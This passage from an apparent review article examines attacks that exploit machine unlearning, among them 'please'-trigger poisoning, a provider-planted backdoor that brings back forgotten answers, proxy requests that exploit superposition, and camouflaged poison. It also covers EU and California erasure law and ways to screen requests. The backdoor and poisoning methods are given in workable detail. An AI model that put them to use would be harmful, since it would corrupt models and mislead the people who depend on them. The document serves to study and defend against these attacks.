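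For LLaMA, this restored performance to at least the level without an attack. For Mistral, it recovered only part of the loss, and with NPO it also lowered the score on ordinary questions from 58.4 to 43.8 per cent. The remedy can also make forgetting less complete. With gradient difference, LLaMA reproduced 19.9 per cent of the answers it was supposed to forget, compared with 0.8 per cent when the remedy was not used. Ren and colleagues set $\eta$ from 2 to 40 depending on the data set, the model and the method, so a provider may have to tune it for each case.

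They also tested two existing defences against poisoned data. Further training on clean text brought LLaMA's score on "please" questions back to 53.7 per cent, averaged over the three methods, but it also restored much of the forgotten material. Removing the examples with the highest loss did little, because polite questions are too ordinary to have unusually high loss.

The learned behaviour resembles a backdoor with an everyday word as its trigger, but the attacker can only make the model respond with ignorance or nonsense, not choose what it says. The attack needs no earlier access to the training data, which makes it simpler than the camouflaged attacks but much less precise.

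### When the provider is the attacker

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting to Forget*, built a backdoor that lets a trigger in the prompt bring back an answer the model seems to have forgotten. In one example, the unlearned model answers "the Golden Snitch", from the Harry Potter books, only when the prompt begins with a phrase such as "current year: 2025".

The attacker here is the party that carries out the unlearning, and the person who asked for the deletion is a victim. The attacker has full access to the model, the data and the loss. It might be a company that publishes a modified open-weight model, which anyone can download, and claims to have honoured people's deletion requests.

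The attacker makes copies $P$ of some examples in the forget set, adds the trigger to the prompts, and keeps the original answers. It then minimises

$$\ell_f(\theta;F)+\gamma\,\ell_r(\theta;R\cup P).$$

The first term trains the model to forget the answers, and the second trains it to keep giving them when the trigger is present. In the experiment comparing triggers, the copies made up 10 per cent of the forget set.

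A trigger at the start of the prompt restored the forgotten answers much better than one in the middle or at the end. Shang and colleagues connect this with attention sinks. Attention is the weight a language model gives each earlier word when it processes a new one, and the first few positions tend to receive a large share even if the words there mean little. A trigger in those positions can therefore influence everything that follows. After backdoor training, attention to the trigger rose much more when it was at the start of the prompt than when it was in the middle. Shang and colleagues also added a term to the loss that controls the size of the internal vectors at the first positions, which made the backdoor more consistent.

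An outside auditor who only asks questions about the forgotten subject would pass this model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* describes the weakness this attack exploits, which is that the auditor cannot tell from the answers whether the knowledge is gone. But a malicious requester could not carry out the attack alone, because someone who controls only the forget set cannot make the provider train the model to keep the forgotten answers.

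### Damaging a subject without naming it

A provider might refuse a request to make a model forget a particular company or religion because the request names the target. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this called the Proxy Unlearning Attack. The attacker asks the provider to forget other subjects, called proxies, that the model represents in nearly the same way as the target. The attacker submits only a list of names, without planting anything or writing a forget set.

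The attack relies on superposition. A neural network has to represent more things than it has internal dimensions, so the directions it uses for different things overlap. Suppose a model represents subject A by the direction $(1,0)$ and subject B by $(0.9,0.44)$. Both have a length of about 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. If the provider erases everything along A's direction, B shrinks to $(0,0.44)$ and loses more than half its length. Real unlearning erases less cleanly, but training that changes A's representation will still tend to change B's.

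To find proxies, the attacker puts each name into the same set of questions and records the model's internal state at every layer. Raw states all point in roughly similar directions, whatever they represent, so the attacker first rescales them. If $h_a^{(l)}$ is the state for subject $a$ at layer $l$, and $C^{(l)}$ is the covariance matrix of the states at that layer, the overlap is

$$\rho^{(l)}(a,b)=\cos\!\Big((C^{(l)})^{-1/2}h_a^{(l)},\ (C^{(l)})^{-1/2}h_b^{(l)}\Big).$$

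Li, Zhu and colleagues count two subjects as superposed if their overlap reaches 0.9 in any layer. The attacker avoids candidates that overlap with almost everything, because forgetting them would damage the whole model.

The experiments used up to 100,000 Wikidata subjects as possible proxies. The targets came from three collections covering general facts, medical terms and social groups. Another language model graded answers to three questions about each subject as 0, 0.5 or 1. The scores below are averages over the three collections and two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO. The last column refers to the researchers' own defence, SAUP.

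| Model | Subjects | Original score | After the attack | After the attack and SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | targets, never requested | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | proxies, requested | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | unrelated | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | targets, never requested | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | proxies, requested | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
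| Qwen 2.5 7B | unrelated | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The targets lost at least as much as the subjects the provider was trying to remove, possibly because the attacker chose several proxies for each target and their effects add up. Some of the attacked models' answers were obviously broken, such as "Nintendo is known as Nintendo known known known", but many were fluent and false, including one that described Australia as a 2008 science fiction film.

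A control experiment replaced the chosen proxies with the same number of randomly chosen subjects. Targets then lost 0.05 points on average instead of 0.33, so the choice of proxies clearly matters, but it is less clear that hidden overlap is the reason. The random requests were matched for size but not for how thoroughly the model forgot the requested subjects. The proxies' names were also somewhat similar in meaning to their targets' names, averaging 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li, Zhu and colleagues give no figure for random pairs, so we can't tell how high that is. A control with proxies chosen only for similar meaning would help.

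Their measurements also suggest that the overlap depends on how one measures it. For 30 matched pairs of targets and proxies, the similarity was almost exactly 1 when the model read the bare names. When it read the names inside questions, the similarity averaged 0.26, compared with 0.13 for pairs with an unrelated subject. The attack still caused damage, but "nearly the same representation" is too strong a description of what the model uses when it answers.

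An attacker without access to the provider's model can search for proxies on a related one. When the provider used Qwen 2.5 7B, proxies chosen on the smaller 3B version lowered the targets' scores by 0.09 to 0.17, and those chosen on the 14B version lowered them by 0.15 to 0.29. Proxies chosen with direct access to the 7B model lowered them by 0.15 to 0.36. All three models belong to the same family, and the researchers did not test the attack across families. Someone attacking a closed commercial model may have no published model from the same family to use.

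Eligibility is probably the greatest obstacle to the attack. The attacker may request deletion of any subject in a pool of 10,000 to 100,000, whereas a real person can usually ask only about themselves or their own work. The attack was also stronger with more proxies per target. LLaMA's score on social groups fell by 0.12 with one proxy and by 0.42 with sixteen. To use sixteen, an attacker would need sixteen people or rights holders who overlap with the target and are willing to make requests. But many honest people making requests could cause the same damage by accident, and Li, Zhu and colleagues rightly treat that as part of the problem.

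Unlearning more gently does not help much, because a provider who stops early protects the targets mainly by not honouring the deletion request. In one series of tests on LLaMA with gradient ascent, the targets' score fell by 0.07 and the proxies' by 0.03 after one pass through the data. After eight passes, the scores had fallen by 0.86 and 0.80.

SAUP, short for Superposition-Aware Unlearning Protection, leaves the request and the unlearning method alone and adds a step on each side. Before unlearning, the provider compares the requested names with a list of protected subjects, using the same measure of overlap as the attacker. Afterwards, it retrains the model on the endangered subjects while trying not to bring the requested ones back. It minimises

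$$\lambda_V L_V+\lambda_R L_R-\lambda_U L_U+\lambda_{\mathrm{dec}}L_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The provider should lower $L_V$, the loss on the endangered subjects, and $L_R$, the loss on unrelated subjects, while keeping $L_U$, the loss on the requested subjects, high. $L_{\mathrm{dec}}$ penalises any remaining overlap between the endangered and the requested subjects. The provider also removes from the gradient of $L_V$ any part that would help the model relearn the requested subjects. For example, if the gradient of $L_V$ is $(3,4)$ and the gradient of $L_U$ is $(1,0)$, the provider uses $(0,4)$.

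SAUP restored most of the lost knowledge about the targets, but on LLaMA it also undid about two fifths of the requested forgetting. The worst case was NPO on general facts, where the proxies' score fell from 0.83 to 0.29 after unlearning and rose to 0.59 after SAUP. A provider required to delete that information could hardly call the request completed. On Qwen, SAUP brought back little of the information meant to be forgotten, but unlearning had not removed much of it.

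In these tests, the provider's protected lists always included the attacked targets, and the provider checked for overlap with the same measure and threshold that the attacker had used to choose proxies. A real provider has to guess which subjects need protection. An attacker could also look for proxies that fall just below the threshold, and the researchers did not test whether those would still do damage.

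A simpler alternative is to check the model's answers after unlearning. This missed between 25 and 35 per cent of the subjects that the overlap measure had marked as endangered when one question was asked per subject, and between 5 and 18 per cent when all the questions were used. Some of the missed subjects may have been unharmed, since the overlap measure only predicts risk. But repairs based on this check also restored more of the subjects requested for deletion than SAUP did.

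### Letting the provider write the forget set

A provider can prevent some of these attacks by not letting the requester supply the text to be forgotten. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes MAGE, a system in which the requester gives only a name, plus a short description if the name is ambiguous. The provider then builds the forget set from what the model has memorized about the target, without needing the original training data.

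MAGE queries the model about the subject many times and records which people, places and works appear in the answers. If an item $v$ appears in 8 of 10 answers, it scores 0.8, and MAGE discards low-scoring items as probable noise. It repeats this for each item it keeps, building a network of associations. For Taylor Swift, the network might link her to a song and the song to a year. To form the forget set, MAGE turns strong links into questions whose answer is the subject. It also generates questions about closely related subjects, such as other singers, and trains the model to keep answering those.

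On RWKU, MAGE worked about as well as forget sets written using Wikipedia and a second language model. With NPO, the average score on questions about the forgotten people fell from 67.8 to 33.0 per cent, compared with 36.9 per cent for the best of the alternatives. But scores also fell on related subjects, from 69.0 to 40.4 per cent, and on TriviaQA, a general quiz, from 40.6 to 16.6 per cent. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe MAGE as preserving the model's overall usefulness. That description is reasonable for a broad exam such as MMLU, where the score fell by about a point, but not for factual recall. With gradient ascent, MAGE did less damage but also removed much less of the targeted knowledge.

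MAGE stops the attack by Ren and colleagues, in which the requester must put "please" into the forget set. It also blocks requests that include somebody else's text, and any other direct attack by a requester that depends on altered or invented records. Li, Zhang and colleagues also cite the backdoor by Shang and colleagues as a danger of forget sets supplied from outside. In that attack, however, the provider is malicious, and letting the provider write the forget set would give it more control.

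The Proxy Unlearning Attack needs only a list of names, so an attacker can submit it to MAGE unchanged. Its collateral damage comes from the model's own representations, not from the requester's text. MAGE's questions about related subjects might protect a target that the model often mentions together with the proxy, but proxies are useful to the attacker when their connection to the target isn't obvious. Nobody seems to have tested the attack against MAGE.

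A provider-written forget set would also hinder a camouflaged backdoor, because the requester could no longer specify the exact documents to remove. The provider would ask the model about a subject without using the trigger, and would probably never see what the camouflage had taught it. The requester would still have some indirect influence, because anyone who published text about the subject has helped shape what the model recalls.

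### Has anyone shown the full attack?

No one seems to have published a demonstration of the full sequence of planting, camouflage and deletion on a language model. Shang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that earlier work on implanting backdoors through unlearning had not covered generative models. The clean-label attack by Zhao and colleagues includes all three steps but targets image classifiers.

The planting step looks feasible. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) cites Souly et al. (2025) for the claim that language models can learn a rare behaviour from a small number of poisoned examples, and concludes that poisoning pretraining data is a real threat. One person could publish that many documents, however large the training set is.

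Camouflage increases the number of documents an attacker must publish, but the total could still be manageable. In the image attacks, the attacker used from one camouflage sample per three poison samples to five per poison sample. At the same ratios, 100 poisoned text documents would need between about 33 and 500 camouflage documents, which someone with a few websites could publish. It is unknown whether these ratios hold for text, or whether documents that pair a trigger with normal text would keep a backdoor inactive in a language model.

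The deletion step is the most doubtful, and its outcome may depend on the unlearning method. In an invented example, a poisoned and camouflaged model responds to the trigger with a normal reply with a probability of 0.90, the attacker's reply with 0.08, and something else with 0.02. Gradient ascent on the camouflage lowers the probability of the normal reply. If that falls to 0.10 and the others grow in proportion, the attacker's reply rises to 0.72 and the backdoor becomes active. With IDK, the provider instead trains the model to reply "I don't know" after the trigger. If that reply takes up 0.90 of the probability, the attacker's reply falls to about 0.01, and the same deletion request would make the trigger useless.

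The poison also has to survive until the attacker makes the request. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tested six models and found that unlearning one backdoor often weakened others. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same in language-model agents, where unlearning one known backdoor removed 52 of 60 others installed alongside it. In both studies, researchers unlearned a backdoor, whereas a malicious request would have the provider unlearn the text that suppresses one. The results still suggest that a provider who removes one attacker's backdoor might disable another attacker's poison without knowing it was there.

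The attack may also work without fine-tuning. Providers periodically train new models, and a provider might honour earlier requests by leaving the deleted documents out of the next training set. This would be exact unlearning with a delay, and the new model would learn from the poison without the camouflage. But an attacker willing to wait for a new model could publish the poison shortly before its training, without needing the camouflage or the deletion request.

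## Erasure law and how deletion requests are handled in practice

Every attack that uses planted camouflage depends on the owner changing the model after a deletion request, so it fails if the owner deletes the stored files but keeps using the same model. Privacy law often requires the owner to delete the files, but regulators disagree about whether it also requires changing the model.

### The right to erasure

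In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs deletion requests for personal data. Article 17 gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay", but only if one of six grounds applies (*CHAPTER III*, published by Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD).

Withdrawing consent is the easiest ground for an attacker to use, because the requester doesn't have to give a reason. It works only if the owner relied on consent and has no other legal basis for using the data. If the owner relied on its legitimate interests, the requester has to object for reasons relating to their particular situation, and the owner can refuse if it has overriding grounds. A requester can also argue that the owner no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The remaining grounds are unlawful processing, a legal duty to erase, and data that an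 online service collected from a child.

Article 17 also has five exceptions, which cover freedom of expression, legal duties and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. None covers damage to a model, so an owner who suspects that a deletion will activate a backdoor can't refuse it for that reason alone. The exception for legal claims might let the owner keep the records as evidence, separately from the training data.

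Under Article 12, the owner must tell the requester within one month what it has done, and can take two further months if the request is complex or there are many requests. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and mention the right to complain to a regulator or go to court. It can ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. That check would hinder an attacker who uploaded records through several false accounts, but someone who used a real name would pass it.

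The owner can charge a fee for a request or refuse it if it is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but the owner has to prove that it is. This is the most promising legal basis for refusing a malicious deletion request, since it applies to erasure as well as the other rights in the chapter.

### Refusing a request as abusive

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified this rule in March 2026. According to the press release for its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a man living in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany. Thirteen days later, he asked for access to the data the company held about him. The company refused, arguing that he made such requests in order to claim compensation.

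The court held that an organisation may refuse even a first request if the requester's only purpose is to claim compensation for an alleged breach. According to the law firm Heuking's *ECJ* (2026), the organisation must show both that the request formally met the GDPR's requirements and that the requester made it only to create the conditions for a damages claim, with no interest in checking how the organisation used the data.

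A malicious unlearning request is much the same, in that it is formally valid but its real purpose is to change a model's predictions rather than to protect anyone's privacy. But the judgment concerned access, and the court has not yet applied its reasoning to a request like this. Access requests let people check what an organisation does with their data, so an improper purpose is fairly easy to define. It is harder to define for erasure requests, because a person who withdraws consent doesn't have to explain why.

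Proving abuse would be harder than making the legal argument. The law firm HSF Kramer writes in *When does a first DSAR become excessive* that intent matters more than the number of requests. Relevant evidence includes the requester's conduct and the time between supplying the data and making the request. An attacker can defeat the timing test by waiting, which most of these attacks already involve. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU* mentions media reports and blog posts about serial requests as possible evidence against the requester in *Brillen Rottler*, but someone who attacks one model once leaves no such pattern. In *When access requests become abusive*, the privacy blog datenschutz notizen expects the threshold for abuse to be hard to meet even for access requests.

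In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to make it easier for organisations to refuse abusive access requests. The wording on abuse did not cover erasure requests, but the proposal would also have lowered the burden of proof for calling any request excessive. This could help an owner faced with a suspicious deletion request.

For now, refusing a deletion request is legally riskier for an owner than granting one. The GDPR allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for violating people's data rights. Actual fines can be much smaller; the Dutch regulator fined one company 6,000 euros for ignoring removal requests. But an owner faces no comparable penalty simply for granting a request that turns out to be malicious.

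### Deleting records and changing the model

Deleting stored records, keeping them out of future training and removing their influence from a deployed model are different tasks, and an owner can do the first without the other two. Papers on these attacks often treat all three as a single duty of erasure.

The law clearly requires stored records to be deleted when a ground for erasure applies and no exception does. This includes copies in training sets as well as those in customer databases.

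Deleting the records mostly keeps them out of future training, because a developer cannot train on data it no longer has. The law is less clear about data the developer later collects again from the web. A successful objection under Article 21 obliges the developer to stop using the data, whereas Article 17 covers erasing data the developer already holds.

The duty to remove a record's influence from a model depends first on whether the model contains personal data. Ireland's regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's national privacy regulators. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training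 set directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant. Regulators must consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

If a model passes the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) test for anonymity, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, so nobody can use Article 17 to demand a change to it. If it fails, the right to erasure may apply to the model itself, but the EDPB does not prescribe how the owner should comply. The EDPB mentions unlearning among voluntary safeguards that can help an owner justify using personal data without consent. It also lists techniques for removing or suppressing personal data after training among measures that go beyond what the law requires. Neither passage creates a general duty to unlearn.

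Regulators have also disagreed about whether models store personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not, so people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. In an opinion issued five months later, the EDPB did not accept that as a general rule.

A regulator that finds unlawful processing can go much further. According to the EDPB, the regulator may order the owner to erase part of the data set or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole data set or the model. It may also consider whether retraining would repair the violation. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission required the photo storage company Everalbum in 2021 to delete the face-recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. These orders are penalties for an owner's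 own conduct, not a routine response to one person's request.

The legal test also differs from the technical definition of unlearning: it concerns whether someone can extract personal data from the model, whereas unlearning is measured by how closely the model matches a retrained one. Suppose 300 camouflage pictures have taught a moderation filter to keep calling one photograph "unsafe". The filter may reveal nothing about the person who uploaded the pictures, even though its behaviour depends on them. Its owner could then lawfully delete the pictures without changing the filter, and the attack would stay dormant.

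This reasoning does not apply to every image classifier. The EDPB warns that outsiders may be able to infer whether someone's data was in the training set, even if no one could isolate a record in the model. The owner of a classifier trained on faces or medical scans would need to assess it carefully before calling it anonymous.

### California's deletion rules

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them. The business normally has 45 days to respond and can extend this by another 45. As in Europe, it may refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive requests but must be able to justify the refusal.

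California's definition of personal information addresses AI more explicitly than the EU's. Since January 2025, the statute has stated that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. This makes it harder for a company to argue that a model can never contain personal information. But the definition does not specify how to delete information from a model, and it covers only systems that can output that information. The moderation filter would probably fall outside the definition because the filter outputs only "safe" or "unsafe".

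A separate law, the Delete Act, created a single website through which Californians can send a deletion request to every registered data broker. Brokers have had to process these requests since August 2026. The system is poorly suited to a camouflaged attack because a request covers a person's information as a whole, so an attacker cannot delete only the camouflage and leave the poison. It also applies to companies that sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship, not to a platform that trains on its own users' uploads.

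### Are planted records the requester's personal data?

The GDPR gives people rights over data about themselves, not over everything they have uploaded. Many attack experiments use pictures of trucks, deer and traffic signs. A photograph of a deer contains no information about the photographer, but the account name, upload time and location attached to it may.

The definition of personal data is a little broader than it looks. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU held that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data about the candidate because they reflect that person's knowledge and reasoning. A social media post or a conversation with a chatbot could qualify too. Someone who uploads 300 stock photographs with a faint pattern on them has a weaker case that the images are personal data, at least once the platform has removed the link to the account.

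Faces and medical records clearly do qualify, but the attacker then has to avoid having the poison erased along with the camouflage. Suppose both are photographs of the attacker, planted in the training data of a face-recognition system. If the attacker asks for all their data to be erased, the owner will delete both. The attacker has to limit the request to certain pictures, or use photographs of two people and have only one of them make the request. Article 17 doesn't prevent a person from asking for only some of their data to be erased, but a request for one particular half of someone's photographs would look odd.

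An attacker may not need Article 17, because a service's terms or settings may let users delete uploads whenever they like, whether or not the uploads are personal data. This is probably the simplest route, since users don't have to give a legal ground. The EDPB also suggests honouring erasure requests when none of the six grounds applies, as one of its voluntary safeguards. This would be good for privacy but would also make it easier to have planted records deleted. However, an owner that grants deletions voluntarily can attach conditions that it could not attach to a legal right.

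Copyright gives an attacker a more limited route to deletion. EU law allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible works, but rights holders can opt their works out of commercial mining. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable. An attacker who took the planted photographs owns the rights in them and could opt them out. However, the rule covers copying works for analysis and has no procedure for removing what a finished model has learned. An opt-out would matter mainly if the developer collected its training data again and excluded those works.

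One deletion request can also affect more than one model. Article 19 requires an organisation that erases personal data to inform everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If a platform shared its image collection with three developers, a single request to the platform might lead all three to remove the camouflage from their copies, even if the attacker did not know who they were.

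### How organisations handle requests

In 2025, thirty-two European regulators contacted 7,943 organisations to examine how they handle erasure in practice. They received 764 answers, which the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) summarises. More than half of the answers came from public bodies, so the results describe town councils and government agencies better than AI companies.

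Most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70 per cent received fewer than ten a year. A request naming hundreds of uploads would stand out at such an organisation. A large platform with automatic deletion is a better target, because no employee has to read the request.

Seventeen regulators found organisations whose internal procedure for erasure requests was missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed. The EDPB recommends involving legal or compliance staff when an organisation refuses or postpones a request. These staff can check identity, legal grounds and retention periods, but they are unlikely to recognise a camouflage sample. Screening for a planted attack requires someone who can examine the records and the model together.

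Some common shortcuts would accidentally stop an attack. Many organisations anonymise data instead of deleting it, often to keep it for statistics. If a platform removes the account name from a picture of a deer but leaves the picture in the training set, the camouflage stays in place. Removing the link to the uploader might be enough to make such a picture truly anonymous. The regulators found that other organisations only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion.

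Back-ups raise a similar timing issue. The EDPB accepts that changing a back-up is not always advisable, but it expects organisations to keep track of erasure requests and apply them to any system they restore. Regulators have not settled what "without undue delay" means even for back-ups, so the owner of a trained model that contains personal data would take a risk by relying on the same reasoning to delay deletions until the next training run.

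A model owner who suspects that an erasure request is malicious can restrict the use of the data under Article 18 while assessing the request. The EDPB recommends this step when an organisation is unsure whether to grant erasure. With the extension, the owner has up to three months to respond. The owner should not retrain without the disputed records during that period, because leaving them out temporarily has the same effect on the new model as deleting them.

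### What large AI services do

Public information suggests that developers of large language models handle deletion requests mostly with filters and changes to future training. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block the answer only by filtering all information about that person. Such a filter sits between the model and the user and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

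When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025, it told users that it would not use deleted conversations for future training. It also said that if users later switched off the training setting, their earlier data would remain in training runs already under way and in models already trained.

No large provider of language models seems to promise publicly that it will change a deployed model's parameters in response to an individual request. If so, the on-demand unlearning service that several attack papers assume is closer to a research proposal than to what these companies offer. A company can, however, retrain a smaller model such as a spam filter or product recommender every week, so a deleted record may be gone from the model within a week without anyone calling this unlearning.

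### One request, several outcomes

In the earlier moderation filter example, the attacker has uploaded 300 poison samples and 300 camouflage samples from one account and now asks the platform to delete the camouflage samples. The table assumes that both the poison and the camouflage work as intended.

| The platform's response | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Filters some outputs, but keeps the data and the model | none |
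| Removes the account details and keeps the pictures for training | none |
| Deletes the stored pictures and keeps using the same model | none while that model stays in use |
| Deletes the pictures and retrains from scratch on its usual schedule | activates at the next training run |
| Deletes the pictures and retrains at once | activates at once |
| Deletes the pictures and applies an approximate update | may activate, but less reliably |
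| Deletes everything from the account and retrains | none, because the poison goes too |

Scheduled retraining is the most realistic way for the attack to succeed, because the platform doesn't need to know about unlearning. It only has to delete the data that the law or its own terms require it to delete, and later train a new model on the rest.

But the attacker loses much of the control over timing that made camouflage attractive. If the platform takes up to three months to delete the pictures and retrains every three months, the attack could activate anywhere from a few days to nearly six months after the request. An attacker who wants a photograph to pass the filter shortly before an election would need to know the schedule and send the request early.

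Scheduled retraining also gives the platform another chance to catch the backdoor. If the platform inspects every new model before using it, it will inspect the next one after the camouflage is gone. The attacker's main remaining advantage over uploading poison just before a scheduled run is that the poison entered the collection long ago, when the samples around it made it look harmless.

Some platforms keep training the old model and never retrain from scratch. If they use only new uploads, the effects of the poison and the camouflage should both fade. If they also reuse stored data, the model will keep training on the poison without the camouflage, and the backdoor may gradually become active.

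Deleting everything from the account is the safest way to grant the request in this example. It may breach the platform's promises to an honest user who wanted to remove only some old pictures, so the platform would have to make this a condition in advance or limit it to suspicious cases. Deleting the whole account's data fails if the attacker used a second account for the poison.

### Has it happened?

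There seems to be no public report of anyone using a deletion request to activate a planted attack on a real service. Researchers ran the experiments on their own models, mostly with standard data sets. In the closest test on a commercial product, Geiping and colleagues uploaded poisoned images to Google's Cloud AutoML, but that test involved neither camouflage nor deletion.

People do misuse data rights for other purposes. The *Brillen Rottler* judgment came about because organisations had complained of requests whose real aim was compensation. Such a scheme needs little more than a newsletter form and an email, whereas a camouflaged attack needs hundreds of planted records and a model owner who retrains. It would be unsurprising if nobody had yet thought such an attack worth the effort.

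The lack of reports is only weak evidence, though. A successful targeted attack causes a single wrong prediction, which an owner would probably mistake for ordinary error. To find the cause, an investigator would want to compare the model before and after the deletion and examine the deleted records, but an owner that had followed the law would normally have erased those records by then.

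## Screening deletion requests

The best time to examine a deletion request is before granting it, while the model owner still has the records and the unchanged model. Granting the request usually erases the records that an investigator would later need. The simplest check, and the natural first one, is whether the records were ever in the training data. This check matters most when the owner uses approximate unlearning and computes the update from whatever the requester sends.

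### What altered records can do

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, studied a cloud service that does not hold the training data. Users who want pictures deleted upload them again with their labels, and the service makes a gradient-based update from the uploads. The malicious user contributed the original pictures but uploads altered copies. This attacker can only query the model and read its class probabilities.

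A crude version of the attack mixes each picture with one from another class. On CIFAR-10, blending cats into airplanes lowered accuracy on cats by up to 8.1 percentage points, but the method had no effect on two other data sets. A better version, called "pushing", moves each picture towards the model's decision boundary. The attacker queries the model with slightly altered versions of a picture to learn which pixel changes make its prediction less certain. Pushing-I stops just short of the boundary, so the model still predicts the original label and a service that compares the prediction with that label will find no mismatch. Pushing-II moves the picture just across the boundary.

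The table shows overall accuracy after the service unlearned pictures from a single class. STL-10 is a ten-class set of larger photographs.

| Data set | Share of the class deleted | Honest request | Pushing-I | Pushing-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 79.3% | 73.5% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 78.7% | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 51.1% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
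| STL-10 | 10% | 56.6% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| STL-10 | 50% | 50.2% | 49.5% | 32.8% |

On CIFAR-10, where the deleted pictures were airplanes, the smaller malicious request mainly reduced accuracy on airplanes. Accuracy on that class was 81.7 per cent after an honest request to delete 400 pictures and about 29.5 per cent after a malicious one. Airplanes make up a tenth of the test set, so this gap accounts for about 5.2 of the 5.8 points of overall accuracy lost with Pushing-I.

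The attacker can also influence which mistake the model makes. Before any deletion, the model recognised 878 of the test airplanes. After the attacker pushed 2,000 airplane pictures towards "cat" and had them unlearned, the model classified 378 of those 878 as cats, compared with 5 after an honest request. This is close to a targeted attack, although the attacker planted nothing. But the effect depends heavily on the network. With 400 pictures, Pushing-I lowered a VGG network's accuracy by 5.7 points but a ResNet's by only 2.5.

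In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that designed UBA-Inf, caused far greater drops in accuracy with at most 100 images. Their attacker simulates the deletion, measures the updated model's loss on the data that should stay, and works out how each pixel of the forget set affects that loss. The attacker then changes the pixels to increase the loss and repeats the process. In these tests, the model owner used gradient ascent to unlearn. The table shows how far test accuracy fell below its level after an honest request of the same size, when the attacker had full access to the model.

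| Images in the request | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.2 points | 34.6 points |
| 20 | 82.3 points | 69.3 points |
| 50 | 80.8 points | 86.2 points |
| 100 | 81.5 points | 88.3 points |

These are averages over five forget sets, each with the most damaging attack settings the researchers found. An attacker without access to the model can prepare the images on a substitute model. When the researchers did this on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the retained data fell by an average of 48.4 percentage points with 10 images, but by only 3.6 with 100.

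The paper also reports a black-box attack, but the attacker needs to know the loss after each trial deletion, and a real service is very unlikely to carry out hundreds of trial deletions for a stranger. The published figures for this attack conflict. The abstract gives a CIFAR-10 test accuracy of 8.5 per cent after the attack, while the detailed results show accuracy falling by at most 38 points, which would leave it at nearly 50 per cent.

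A theorem in *Unlearn and Burn* helps explain how small changes can do so much harm. It concerns a linear model with two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, whose parameters are the sum of the training records, each multiplied by its label. To unlearn a record, the owner subtracts its term from the sum, which gives exactly the same result as retraining. Let $h_r$ be the correct sum over the $n$ records that remain, and $u$ the vector of length 1 in the same direction. Suppose the attacker requests the deletion of $m$ records but replaces each $x_j$ with $x_j+y_j\varepsilon u$, where $y_j$ is its label. The owner then subtracts an extra $\varepsilon u$ for every record and ends up with

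$$h'=h_r-m\varepsilon u=(\lVert h_r\rVert-m\varepsilon)\,u.$$

If the records have length 1 and far more dimensions than there are records, they are nearly perpendicular, so $\lVert h_r\rVert$ is about $\sqrt n$. Once $m\varepsilon$ exceeds $\sqrt n$, the parameters point the opposite way and the model gets every retained record wrong. With 10,000 retained records and $\varepsilon=0.5$, slightly more than 200 altered records are enough. An unlearning method that works perfectly on genuine records can therefore fail completely when the owner applies it to altered ones.

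### Comparing a request with stored data

An ordinary hash changes if even one pixel changes, so a service that compares hashes will reject every altered picture. It will also reject many honest requests, because a phone or messaging app may have recompressed the user's copy. Hu and colleagues warn that refusing such requests could expose the provider to fines. They also note that if one company trains the model and another hosts it, giving the host a list of hashes could reveal whose data went into the training set.

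A service without stored hashes could try membership inference, which estimates from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given record. Hu and colleagues consider this a poor substitute because it takes a lot of computation and is often wrong, especially for models that perform about as well on new data as on their training data.

The service could instead accept any picture close enough to a stored one. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested six ways of measuring closeness. Four use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when a picture changes slightly. The fifth, LPIPS, compares a neural network's internal representations of two pictures. The sixth measures the distance between the two pictures' pixels and requires the owner to keep the pictures themselves, while the others need only hashes or representations. To imitate honest users, the researchers saved copies of 100 CIFAR-10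 images as JPEG files at various quality settings.

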